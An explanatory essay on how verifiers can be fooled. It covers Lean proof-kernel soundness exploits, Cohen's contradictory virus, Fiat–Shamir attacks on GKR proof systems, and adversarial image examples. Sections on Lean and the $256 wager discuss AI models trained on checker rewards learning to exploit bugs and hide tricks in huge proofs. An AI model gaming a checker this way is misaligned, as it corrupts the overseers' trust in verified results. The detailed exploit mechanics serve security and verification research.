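A single mistake in a proof checker can be enough to let someone prove anything. Suppose someone proves both "2 is even" and "2 is not even". The first statement implies "2 is even or 1 = 0", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. The second statement rules out the first half, so 1 = 0. The same argument works for any other claim. Proof assistants have a special statement called False, which should have no proof, and anyone who proves it can prove every other statement. People who look for kernel bugs therefore usually look for a proof of False.

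Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. For a long time these bugs mattered little in practice, because a mathematician who wants a correct proof is unlikely to hit one by accident and has no reason to look for one.

### Proofs from an unfriendly author

Lean lets users write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can build parts of a proof automatically. Mathematicians rely on them to avoid writing out tedious steps. But a metaprogram can also give the kernel an object that ordinary source code could never produce.

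*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) describes a metaprogram that builds a malformed whole number. Lean's kernel gave two incompatible answers when it compared this number with a certain large number, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Two tools that people used to check submitted proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the false proof. A third, comparator, rejected it because comparator writes a proof out as text and reads it back before checking it, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one.

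In the discussion that followed, Henrik Böving, who helped build comparator, explained that everyday Lean "assumes its user is kind and well intended". This assumption lets the developers take shortcuts that make Lean fast. Böving thought the resulting weaknesses were probably impossible or very hard to remove from everyday Lean, and that a separate checker should deal with hostile proofs. Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked why anyone other than an AI company should care whether somebody could cheat Lean. He was more worried about a malicious proof file attacking the computer of whoever opened it.

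A proof checker gives a clear yes or no, so AI companies can train a model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its proof. If the checker accepts a false proof, the model gets the same reward, and training will tend to favour whatever trick produced it. As models improve, they may also get better at finding such tricks.

There is little sign so far that AI agents have exploited bugs in proof checkers without being asked to. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December 2026 that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he calls the concern theoretical and the apparent examples publicity stunts. But he also describes a short spike in kernel bugs during 2026, which he attributes to AI models becoming very good at finding them.

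In an experiment in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, searched for proofs of False with tips from experts. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda and lean4lean are independent checkers for Lean proofs. The tips for Rocq were more precise than those for Lean, so Rocq is not necessarily the weaker system. Finding none in Lean's kernel was also poor evidence that it had no bugs, as people found several over the summer.

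### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language, Rust.

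The disproof exploited the way Lean's kernel handles inductive types. An inductive type is a data type that the user defines by listing the ways to build it. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a family tree is defined as a person together with a list of family trees.

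To check a definition like this, the kernel replaces the nested part, here the list of family trees, with a temporary helper type. Some types take parameters that don't affect their contents. The helper type left out these parameters, and the kernel checked only the helper type, so the user could set such a parameter to anything, even a meaningless expression.

Kumar's disproof put a bad field lookup there. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the lookup reads a field that belongs to one kind of record from a record of an unrelated kind. A definition containing this lookup can lead to a proof of False, and so to a disproof of the Collatz conjecture or any other statement.

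An ordinary Lean file could not have exploited the bug, because the elaborator checks the parameter and reports an error. The disproof avoided that check by using a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel.

The developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains why nanoda failed too. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record type. The disproof worked on both checkers because it used an expression that Lean's kernel never checked and nanoda wrongly accepted.

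| Checker | Did it check the parameter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, before the fix | No | Accepted the disproof |
| nanoda, before its own fix | Yes, but not the name of the record type | Accepted the disproof |
| nanoda, after its own fix | Yes, including the name | Rejects it |

Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda, and it had been repaired a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs at around the same time.

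On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which describes the release with the fix and has the same date, warns that the bug could also get a false proof past comparator, because the faulty definition stayed intact when written out as text. It also urges people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda.

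lean4lean had the bug as well. Its author had copied the treatment of inductive types from Lean's own kernel, so the two were not independent at that point. This was the same kind of common-mode failure as the one in the NATS backup.

### Why two checkers can share a false proof

People usually defend using several checkers by arguing, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* does, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about accidental mistakes. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 10,000 and their faults are independent, a randomly chosen false proof has a one in 100 million chance of passing both.

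An attacker, however, only needs a single false proof that both checkers accept. If there are 10^12 possible false proofs, the same assumptions predict that about

10^12 × 10^-8 = 10,000

of them will pass both. A third checker of the same quality would reduce the expected number to one. In reality there is no limit to the length of a proof, so the number of possible false proofs is unlimited. Independence makes the shared failures rare, but it does not make them disappear.

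A second checker makes it harder for an attacker to get a false theorem accepted. Even if each checker has a bug, there may be no obvious way to trigger both in the same proof. The Collatz bug made this unusually easy because Lean's kernel ignored the parameter completely, so an attacker could try using the parameter to trigger any known bug in another checker.

The postmortem concludes that independent checkers still work, since the disproof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep every checker up to date. That seems right, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected this disproof. But somebody who knows which checkers a reviewer will use can look for a proof that gets past all of them, which is a much harder test than the usual argument for independent checkers considers.

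### A fault that depended on matching hashes

Another bug in Lean's kernel was very unlikely to turn up in random testing, because an attacker had to choose expressions whose hashes matched at one moment and differed at another. The kernel uses hashes to compare expressions quickly, much as the certificate authorities used MD5 fingerprints, but it was not built to resist people who look for collisions.

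The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions mean the same thing. To save time, it groups expressions it has found to be equal. If it has found that A equals B and B equals C, it puts all three in one group and can then treat A and C as equal without comparing them. This shortcut is safe only if a direct comparison of A and C would also succeed. For three expressions in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the kernel accepts A = B and B = C but rejects A = C when it compares them directly.

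The kernel used the groups only when the two expressions had the same hash. Otherwise, it compared the expressions directly. So whether A and C counted as equal depended on their hashes, which are unrelated to their meaning.

The exploit turns this into a contradiction in three steps:

1. It defines a new inductive type and adds padding to the expressions, so that their hashes match during one stage of the kernel's work and differ during a later one.
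2. In the earlier stage, the kernel works out what an argument by induction on the new type must provide. It finds A and C equal and expects four items, including an induction hypothesis. In the later stage, it finds A and C different and writes a rule that supplies only three. The next item in line ends up in the place meant for the induction hypothesis.
3. This mix-up produces a statement that the kernel treats as the same thing as the type containing the two values "true" and "false". Lean regards all proofs of one statement as equal. The two values now count as proofs of one statement, so true equals false.

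The kernel rejected the definition if any of the hashes failed to match. Suppose a hash has 32 bits and the exploit needs two matches. Two unrelated expressions match by chance about once in 2^32, or 4.3 billion, attempts. Both matches would occur together about once in 2^64 attempts, which would take roughly 585,000 years for someone testing a million random definitions a second. The definition would also need the right three expressions in the right places. An attacker who can adjust the padding for one match at a time needs only about 2 × 2^32 attempts, which takes less than two and a half hours at the same speed.

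Böving had come close to predicting this in January. The kernel assumes that the hash stored with an expression is the real one, and he was almost willing to bet that somebody could build an expression with a false hash that did "something funny". The later exploit used expressions whose real hashes matched, so it didn't need a false one.

The bug affected several versions of the official kernel, from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0. Writing the proof out as text did not avoid the bug, because the affected kernels made the same mistake when they checked the text. The independent checkers nanoda and lean4lean reject the test, as do most others. The fix replaced the groups with a method that prevents matching hashes from making a failed comparison succeed.

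### The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits published another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. It looks similar to the Collatz disproof, but the kernel was not at fault. The company's staff found the problem while using the model GPT-5.6 to review code (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Trail of Bits).

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so some functions have both a logical definition, which the kernel can use in proofs, and compiled code, which runs much faster. The two should always agree, but they disagreed for a function that extracts part of a string of text. If the starting position was astronomically large, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty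 one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

To use the compiled answer in a proof, the user has to set Lean to trust the compiler. Lean records this trust as an extra axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. Anyone can list a theorem's axioms with a single command. An ordinary mathematical proof in Lean depends on at most three standard axioms, but this one had a fourth, which named the compiled step. A reviewer who ran the command would see the extra axiom and know to be suspicious. The same command would have shown nothing unusual for the Collatz disproof.

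*soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) derived a contradiction in Lean from a program that reads a random byte. Lean ran the program twice, and about a quarter of the time the two results differed in the way the proof needed. At the time, the proof's list of axioms was empty, so nothing warned the reader. Carneiro proposed listing this kind of evaluation as an axiom.

The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory fault in the string function about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it. Like the runtime fault found in the tests of lean-zip, the mistake was in code that some Lean users trust even though it is outside the kernel.

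### How reviewers check a hostile proof

Comparator is the recommended tool for checking a proof from someone who may be dishonest. The reviewer writes a short file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Comparator processes the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what the submitted code can do to the computer, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the submission proves the reviewer's theorem and uses no extra axioms, and that a kernel accepts the exported proof. Since the exported data contain no executable code, they cannot be used to attack the program that reads them.

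The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. Comparator prevents this, so it also blocks other attacks that depend on it.

Comparator cannot help when the kernel wrongly accepts the exported proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for at least five soundness bugs, including those that prompted the July releases. Two of them could let a false proof pass comparator unless the reviewer also used an independent checker. One was the Collatz bug, and the other concerned the rules for recognising which types are logical statements. The developers tightened the treatment of inductive types again in August. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), the kernel now rejects certain misuses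 of the type being defined, which could previously go undetected in places it did not check.

To make independent checkers more reliable, the Lean developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of tests containing valid proofs that a checker should accept and invalid ones that it should reject. In June 2026, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* listed 102 tests with valid proofs and 49 with invalid ones. New exploits can be added, as the Collatz bug and the hash bug were, so that all checker developers can test against them. By December there were 36 checkers. But a perfect score shows only that a checker rejects the invalid proofs already in the collection.

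### Checkers that come with a proof

A stronger defence is to prove that a checker can never accept a false theorem. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one attempt, the lean4lean checker, which Carneiro wrote in Lean so that he could also use Lean to prove theorems about it. The work had already led to one soundness bug being found and fixed, but it covered only parts of the checker. The Collatz bug got through in July 2026 because the verification did not yet cover the handling of nested inductive types.

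Breitner did not want to wait for the rest of the proof. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, he started with a less ambitious idea, a verifying checker instead of a verified one. This program would produce a proof in set theory that each step it took was valid. These proofs would justify each theorem the checker accepted, but would not show that the checker was correct in general. With Claude's help, he got it to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to build and keep so many extra proofs.

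One by-product was a tool that rebuilds complicated inductive types, including nested ones, from a few very simple types and proves that the new versions behave as they should. It could help anyone writing a verified checker, because inductive types had caused much of the trouble. Breitner later wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

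A proof like this should rule out bugs like the ones in the Collatz and hash cases, if it describes the program that actually runs. It also deals with the worry that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction. But users build con-leche with Lean's own tools, so those tools remain in its trusted computing base.

### Seventeen million lines

These defences had an important test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The proof had about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read.

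Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any result someone claims to have checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? The Lean community spent the next day answering them.

The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that several checkers, including nanoda and con-leche, had accepted it. lean4lean also accepted all 175,187 files, although five first hit its time limit.

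Lean 4.36.0 came with versions of con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, that declined the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche that supported the type. Declining a true theorem is inconvenient but does not make a checker unsound.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The evidence is much better than it was for the Collatz disproof, because a false proof would have had to get past Lean's kernel, several independent checkers in different languages, and two checkers with soundness proofs. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of something strange at "approximately zero".

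People could use the checkers to answer three of Buzzard's questions, but had to answer the first themselves. That question was harder to settle for the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the proof had passed checks by community members using programs they had built themselves. But the magazine reported that people were still debating whether the proof answered the original question.

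### A $256 wager

A specialist in computer security and formal methods and a specialist who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms have bet $256 on whether a false proof can go undetected for longer than the Collatz disproof did. The bet is that within a year of their announcement, somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find, with at least two experienced Lean programmers examining and discussing the proof. The flaw may be an exploit of Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity.

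The security specialist expects this to happen. AI companies want to train models on tasks that a program can mark, and Lean proofs are ideal for that. Trained models often find ways to cheat, and they can produce millions of lines of code in which to hide a small trick. The specialist accepts that anyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof could see the trick, but thinks that models will learn to hide their tricks better.

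The Lean programmer also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. An exploit usually has to call unusual functions, which are easy to search for. It also tends to work only when Lean processes it in one particular way. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof causes an error if it is written out as ordinary Lean code, and a reviewer could run this test automatically on every definition in a large proof. The exported proof contains no executable code, so reviewers can safely inspect it in as many ways as they like.

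The programmer has the better argument about kernel exploits. Nobody has to read 17 million lines to run a search or an extra checker, and the checks on the Riemann proof took about a day. The hash bug calls for some caution because it depended on padding that might look harmless, but most independent checkers rejected it without anyone having to notice the padding.

The security specialist seems more likely to win with a subtly wrong statement, a possibility the programmer admits to having thought less about. Every kernel could correctly accept a proof of that statement, and comparator would confirm that the proof matched the reviewer's statement. Someone would still have to notice that the statement did not mean what everybody thought. For a problem like the Riemann Hypothesis, experts have checked the definition long before any proof arrives, but a new result may depend on hundreds of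 definitions that an AI system wrote the same week.

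## Inputs built from the machine's own rules

The people who found bugs in Lean's kernel had to search for them without being sure they would find any. For some other machines, a short argument proves in advance that a bad input exists and shows how to build it by putting the machine, or part of it, inside the input.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) asked whether a program could recognise every computer virus by examining its code. He defined a virus as any program that infects others by changing them to include a copy of itself, even an altered copy.

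Suppose a company sells a detector, D, that always finishes and returns either "virus" or "harmless". An attacker who has D can write a program that Cohen called CV, for "contradictory virus". CV runs D on CV's own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts:

| D's result for CV | What CV then does | D's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" | Infects another program | It missed a virus |
| "Virus" | Nothing | It raised a false alarm |

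D is wrong in both cases, however it works inside. If the company improves D, the old CV may stop working, but the attacker can build a new one around the new version.

CV can obtain its own code without containing a full copy, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. On an ordinary computer, CV can read the file that holds it. A program called a quine can also print its own code without reading any file. It stores most of its code as text and prints that text twice, once as instructions and once as the stored text.

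Cohen used the same method to show that no program can always tell whether two variants of a disguised virus are equivalent. Each variant can run the program on the pair, and the two can then print different things if it returns yes and act the same if it returns no, so the result is wrong either way.

### The link to the halting problem

Alan Turing had used this kind of argument in the 1930s. He asked whether a program could decide, for every other program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. This is called the halting problem. Running the other program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one.

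Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a program will stop or loop forever. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong about this program, so no such H can exist.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, traces the difficulty of detecting viruses to this limit on what computers can do. A perfect virus detector could be used to solve the halting problem. Given any program P, one can redirect everything it writes to temporary files, so that it cannot infect anything, and then add a final instruction that does infect a file. The combined program is a virus only if P stops, so a perfect detector would reveal whether P stops. Evans adds that similar arguments apply to almost any interesting question about what a program does.

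### What a virus detector can still do

Cohen's argument rules out a detector that always answers, never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A detector can still do the first two if it is allowed false alarms. For example, it could approve only programs with no instruction that can change a file. It would let no virus through, but it would reject every word processor. It would also reject CV, which would be a false alarm because CV does nothing when rejected, but nobody needs CV.

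The same compromise applies to proof checkers, since a sound checker may reject some true theorems. Cohen considered a looser compromise, in which a detector catches many viruses but misses some and raises some false alarms.

He also pointed out that any particular virus can be detected. If a virus always starts with the line 1234567, the computer can refuse to run programs that start that way. An attacker who knows about this check can change the line to 123456, which is a simple adaptive attack.

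Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory that runs long enough without new input must repeat an earlier state, and from then on it will loop. In principle, one could therefore solve the halting problem for a real computer by simulating it for as many steps as it has states. But even 1,024 bytes of memory have 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so this method is impractical for virus detection.

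### Replacing the questioner with a hash

The same idea works against systems that certify computations. Blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies, run very slowly, so outside machines do most of their computing. Because those machines may be dishonest, each result must come with a proof that it is correct.

Many of these proofs began as interactive proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering random questions. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a student who locks 100 homework answers in separate boxes. The professor picks ten boxes at random for the student to open. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten opened answers are right is about 1 in 1,700.

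This may convince the professor, but others might suspect that the student bribed her to pick certain boxes. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting a hash function choose the boxes. The student hashes the locked answers, and the result determines which boxes to open. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so one written proof convinces everybody without a conversation.

The student can now cheat by trying again at home. If the hash picks a box with a wrong answer, he can change something and hash again, and after a few thousand attempts he will probably get a selection that avoids his wrong answers. In real systems, retrying is far less likely to work. The blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* describes a system with 2^256 possible questions, of which a cheat can answer only one. After 2^50 attempts, the chance of getting that question is only 2^50 × 2^-256 = 2^-206.

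### The proof with an ideal hash

In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that the Fiat–Shamir method is secure in the random oracle model. This model replaces the hash function with an imaginary one that gives a random answer to each new input and the same answer if an input is repeated. A cheat can learn nothing about an answer without asking for it, so he can only keep trying inputs.

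No one can build a truly random function, because it would need a table with a row for every possible input. Engineers use an ordinary hash function instead and assume that the proof still applies. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) identifies the step that fails. The proof fixes the interactive protocol first and introduces the random function afterwards, so the program whose result is being certified cannot contain that function. A real hash function, however, is short code that anyone can copy into a program.

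Cryptographers had known for decades that a system proven secure with an ideal hash could be insecure with a real one. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed systems that were secure with an ideal hash and insecure with every real one. Barak, and then Goldwasser and Kalai, did the same for the Fiat–Shamir method in the early 2000s.

Arnon and Yogev give a toy protocol, based mainly on Barak's, that shows how these attacks work. The verifier accepts if the prover's program outputs either the claimed result or the verifier's random question. The second condition is harmless in a live conversation because the prover has to fix the program before the question exists. But when a hash supplies the question, the prover can submit a program that computes the hash and so outputs the question.

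Canetti himself told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way." Programmers kept using the Fiat–Shamir method, assuming that the protocols people actually wanted were safe.

### A false proof in a standard system

In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review a draft prize announcement. The prize would go to anyone who could break the Fiat–Shamir method when it used a hash function called Poseidon, in any protocol they chose. Rothblum replied that these terms were too loose because the contrived protocols would qualify. He then began working with Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, and Soukhanov suggested attacking a standard system based on GKR.

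GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum (Ron's brother), is a method for proving that a program produced a certain output. The program must take the form of a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The prover claims to know a secret input for which the circuit gives the stated output. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, describe a widely studied version that works roughly like this:

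1. The verifier stores a short digest of the circuit, usually a hash.
2. The prover sends the claimed output and a commitment, a short string that ties the prover to one secret input.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, and uses it to test the claimed output against the real one.
4. The two sides work back through the circuit layer by layer until only a claim about the input is left, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

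If the output consists of two numbers, a and b, the test in step 3 uses the straight line with height a at X = 0 and height b at X = 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the line for a false output matches the real one for at most one value of r. If r has about 2^128 possible values, the chance of a match is about 2^-128.

With the Fiat–Shamir method, r is no longer random. Both sides compute it as

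r = h(digest of the circuit, claimed output, commitment),

where h is the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues built a circuit that computes the same value. It treats its secret input as the digest of a circuit, computes the commitment to that input, and then computes

γ = h(secret input, (0, 0), commitment).

The circuit outputs γ and γ − 1. These two numbers always differ, so the output can never be (0, 0). The attacker claims that the output is (0, 0) and uses the circuit's own digest as the secret input. Both hashes then cover the same three items, so γ = r.

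The line for the real output is γ − X, which is zero at X = r. The line for the claimed output is zero everywhere, so the two lines agree at r, the only point the verifier tests. The attacker then only has to prove that the real line is zero at r. This is true, so the attacker can follow the rest of the protocol honestly.

For example, suppose the system uses only the numbers 0 to 100, starting again at 0 after 100, and the hash is 37:

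| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 10 | X = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output (37, 36) | 37 | 36 | 27 | 0 |
| Claimed output (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler attack would compute r first and then write it into the circuit. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* explains that this fails because changing the circuit changes its digest, and therefore r. The actual attack avoids this problem by using a circuit that contains instructions for computing r and receives its own digest as an input.

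The certification authorities solved their problem by replacing MD5, but a new hash function doesn't help here because an attacker can copy it into a new circuit, just as Cohen's attacker builds a new CV around an improved detector. The live version of the protocol remains secure because a circuit can't compute the verifier's random number before the verifier picks it.

### Hiding the attack in a useful program

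A circuit that outputs two consecutive numbers is of little use to an attacker. Khovratovich and colleagues therefore showed how to take almost any circuit, choose a false result for it, and build a second circuit that computes exactly the same function but lets an attacker prove the false result.

Let y be the correct result and y* the false one. The new circuit computes y, and ends with the formula

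(a − b)(y − y*) + y*.

This gives y if a − b = 1, and y* if a = b. The circuit sets a = γ and b = γ − 1, so it always outputs the correct result. In the proof, the attacker pretends that a and b were both 0, which would have given y*. The verifier tests the values of a, b, y and y* together at a point derived from the hash. The circuit computes one coordinate of this point in advance, by simulating the start of the proof, and uses it as γ. The real and pretended values agree at that point, so the verifier detects no error.

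In the homework example, this would be a grading program that gives every assignment the right grade. A student with wrong answers could still use it to "prove" that he had passed. Nobody could find the problem by running the program on test assignments, because its grades are all correct.

### The conditions for the attack

The main attack needs four things:

- The attacker must be able to choose or alter the circuit, and must know which hash and commitment the system uses.
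- The system must allow enough layers to compute both of them inside the circuit.
- The secret input must have room for the digest. Two 128-bit numbers are enough for a 256-bit digest.
- The prover must not have to commit to every intermediate step of the computation. Avoiding this work is one of GKR's main attractions.

A reviewer cannot rely on searching the circuit for a copy of the hash function. General-purpose circuits run whatever program they receive as data, so an attacker can supply the hash function with the input. Khovratovich and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, including one that uses a quine. These attacks need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions about the commitment. They did not think their attack applied to the very simple, standard circuits for which people sometimes use GKR.

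Honest circuits also contain these hash functions. Designers often combine proofs by having one proof certify that another was checked, and the circuit for this has to compute the hashes used in the check. Banning circuits that contain these hash functions would therefore rule out a common technique.

The attack affected Expander, a proof system from the company Polyhedra, and apparently several close variants in the research literature. The researchers warned Polyhedra before publishing, and the company quickly released a patch.

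### Making the hash harder to compute

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested making the hash function too deep for the permitted circuits to compute, or limiting the depth of the circuits. They knew of no attack on a system with this protection, but said its security was an open question.

Arnon and Yogev considered such limits highly impractical, because engineers design hash functions to be small and fast, and proof systems to handle large computations. They proposed adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes the conversation so far to get the puzzle, solves it, and hashes the conversation together with the solution to get the next question. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the circuit can do, so the circuit can no longer predict the question. The verifier receives the solution with the proof and can check the solution quickly.

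They proved this method secure in a model where the circuit can also consult the random function. The older proof left out this case, in which the ordinary Fiat–Shamir method is insecure. The new proof applies only to three-message protocols, however, and an attacker might still exploit a weakness in a particular hash function.

### Disagreement about the danger

Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Quanta Magazine that he worried more in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software than about the attack. He thought people were unlikely to choose a program containing the attack, because other programs would probably be more efficient. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), also expected no practical break and called the circumstances "still highly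 contrived".

Canetti thought the attack was probably serious, because programmers often adapt code for different systems and an attacker could slip something into code that is hard to audit. Yogev believed thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

Thaler's argument is good when a few engineers write one program and others review it before anyone relies on it. It is much weaker when strangers can submit their own programs, because an attacker doesn't care about efficiency. The libcrux dispute involved a similar problem, in which source code passed verification and ordinary tests but contained a hidden flaw.

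Schneier also wrote that the result makes it impossible to prove the Fiat–Shamir method secure in general. The contrived protocols had already ruled out a proof that covers all protocols. The new attack also rules out the weaker claim that the method is safe for every protocol not designed to fail.

### Further attacks and partial proofs

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (March 2026) supported Thaler's concern about bugs. It reported that six proof systems, including Expander, could accept false claims because their software did not always hash the whole claim before computing the questions.

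The straight-line test shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the numbers again run from 0 to 100, the real output is (5, 8), and r is 37. The real line is 5 + 3X, so its height at r is 116, which wraps around to 15. If r does not depend on the claimed output, an attacker can compute r first and then claim (15, 15). That claim gives a flat line at 15, which passes the test because it has the same height as the real line at r. If the software had included the claim in the hash, changing the claim would have changed r.

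Programmers can fix this mistake by hashing everything. For this reason, *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for certifying the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's answers, hashes the full public statement and all earlier messages from the prover before each question. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for an internet research group, sets out a general procedure that programmers could follow instead of each inventing their own. But the 2025 attack works even when the software hashes everything correctly.

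In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) extended that attack beyond GKR. Many newer systems run a program to generate a long list of equations, then prove that the equations have a solution. If the hash covers the program but not the equations, an attacker who controls the program may be able to prove a false statement. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. A simple repair is to make the first question depend on a hash of the generated equations. Fenzi proved that the system is then as secure as it would be if no program had generated the equations.

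Other researchers have continued to prove security with an ideal hash. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) does this for several systems, including the well-known Plonk. Before this work, nobody had proved that this way of building proof systems was secure in general, even with an ideal hash. The paper does not cover programs that compute the hash themselves.

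*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) contains a partly machine-checked proof for one use of GKR. The proof assumes that the verifier picks the questions at random, but the running software uses the Fiat–Shamir method. The paper states this difference and cites the 2025 attack as a reason for caution.

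## Image classifiers and the certificates meant to protect them

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". The best ones match people on some standard tests, but an attacker can often change the label by altering the photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference. The attacker can run the classifier to find out how each part of a picture affects the label, just as Cohen's virus writer can run the detector to find out what it will predict.

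These classifiers are neural networks, which compute many weighted sums of their inputs, apply a simple function to each sum, and feed the results into another layer of sums. The last layer gives each label a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights. Because there is no written rule for what a cat looks like, researchers test a narrower specification, that a change too small to matter to a person should not change the label.

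### How tiny changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture, and found changes that people could not see. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different photographs. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture using one network and use it against another.

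Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by e, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by e. Each change pushes the sum upwards, so the total shift is

e·|w₁| + e·|w₂| + … + e·|wₙ| = e·m·n,

where m is the average absolute weight.

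A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so n = 150,528. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Changing every number by that amount shifts the sum by 150,528/255 × m, or about 590m, where m is the average size of a weight. To get the same shift from inputs of average weight, the attacker would have to switch 590 of them from fully dark to fully bright, which anyone would notice.

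Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute size, the typical shift is e·m·√n, or about 1.5m. A tester who adds random noise to photographs could therefore conclude that the classifier is very stable.

A real network has many layers, so a single sum is only a rough model of it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks still behave almost like one large sum because designers build them from simple functions that are easy to train.

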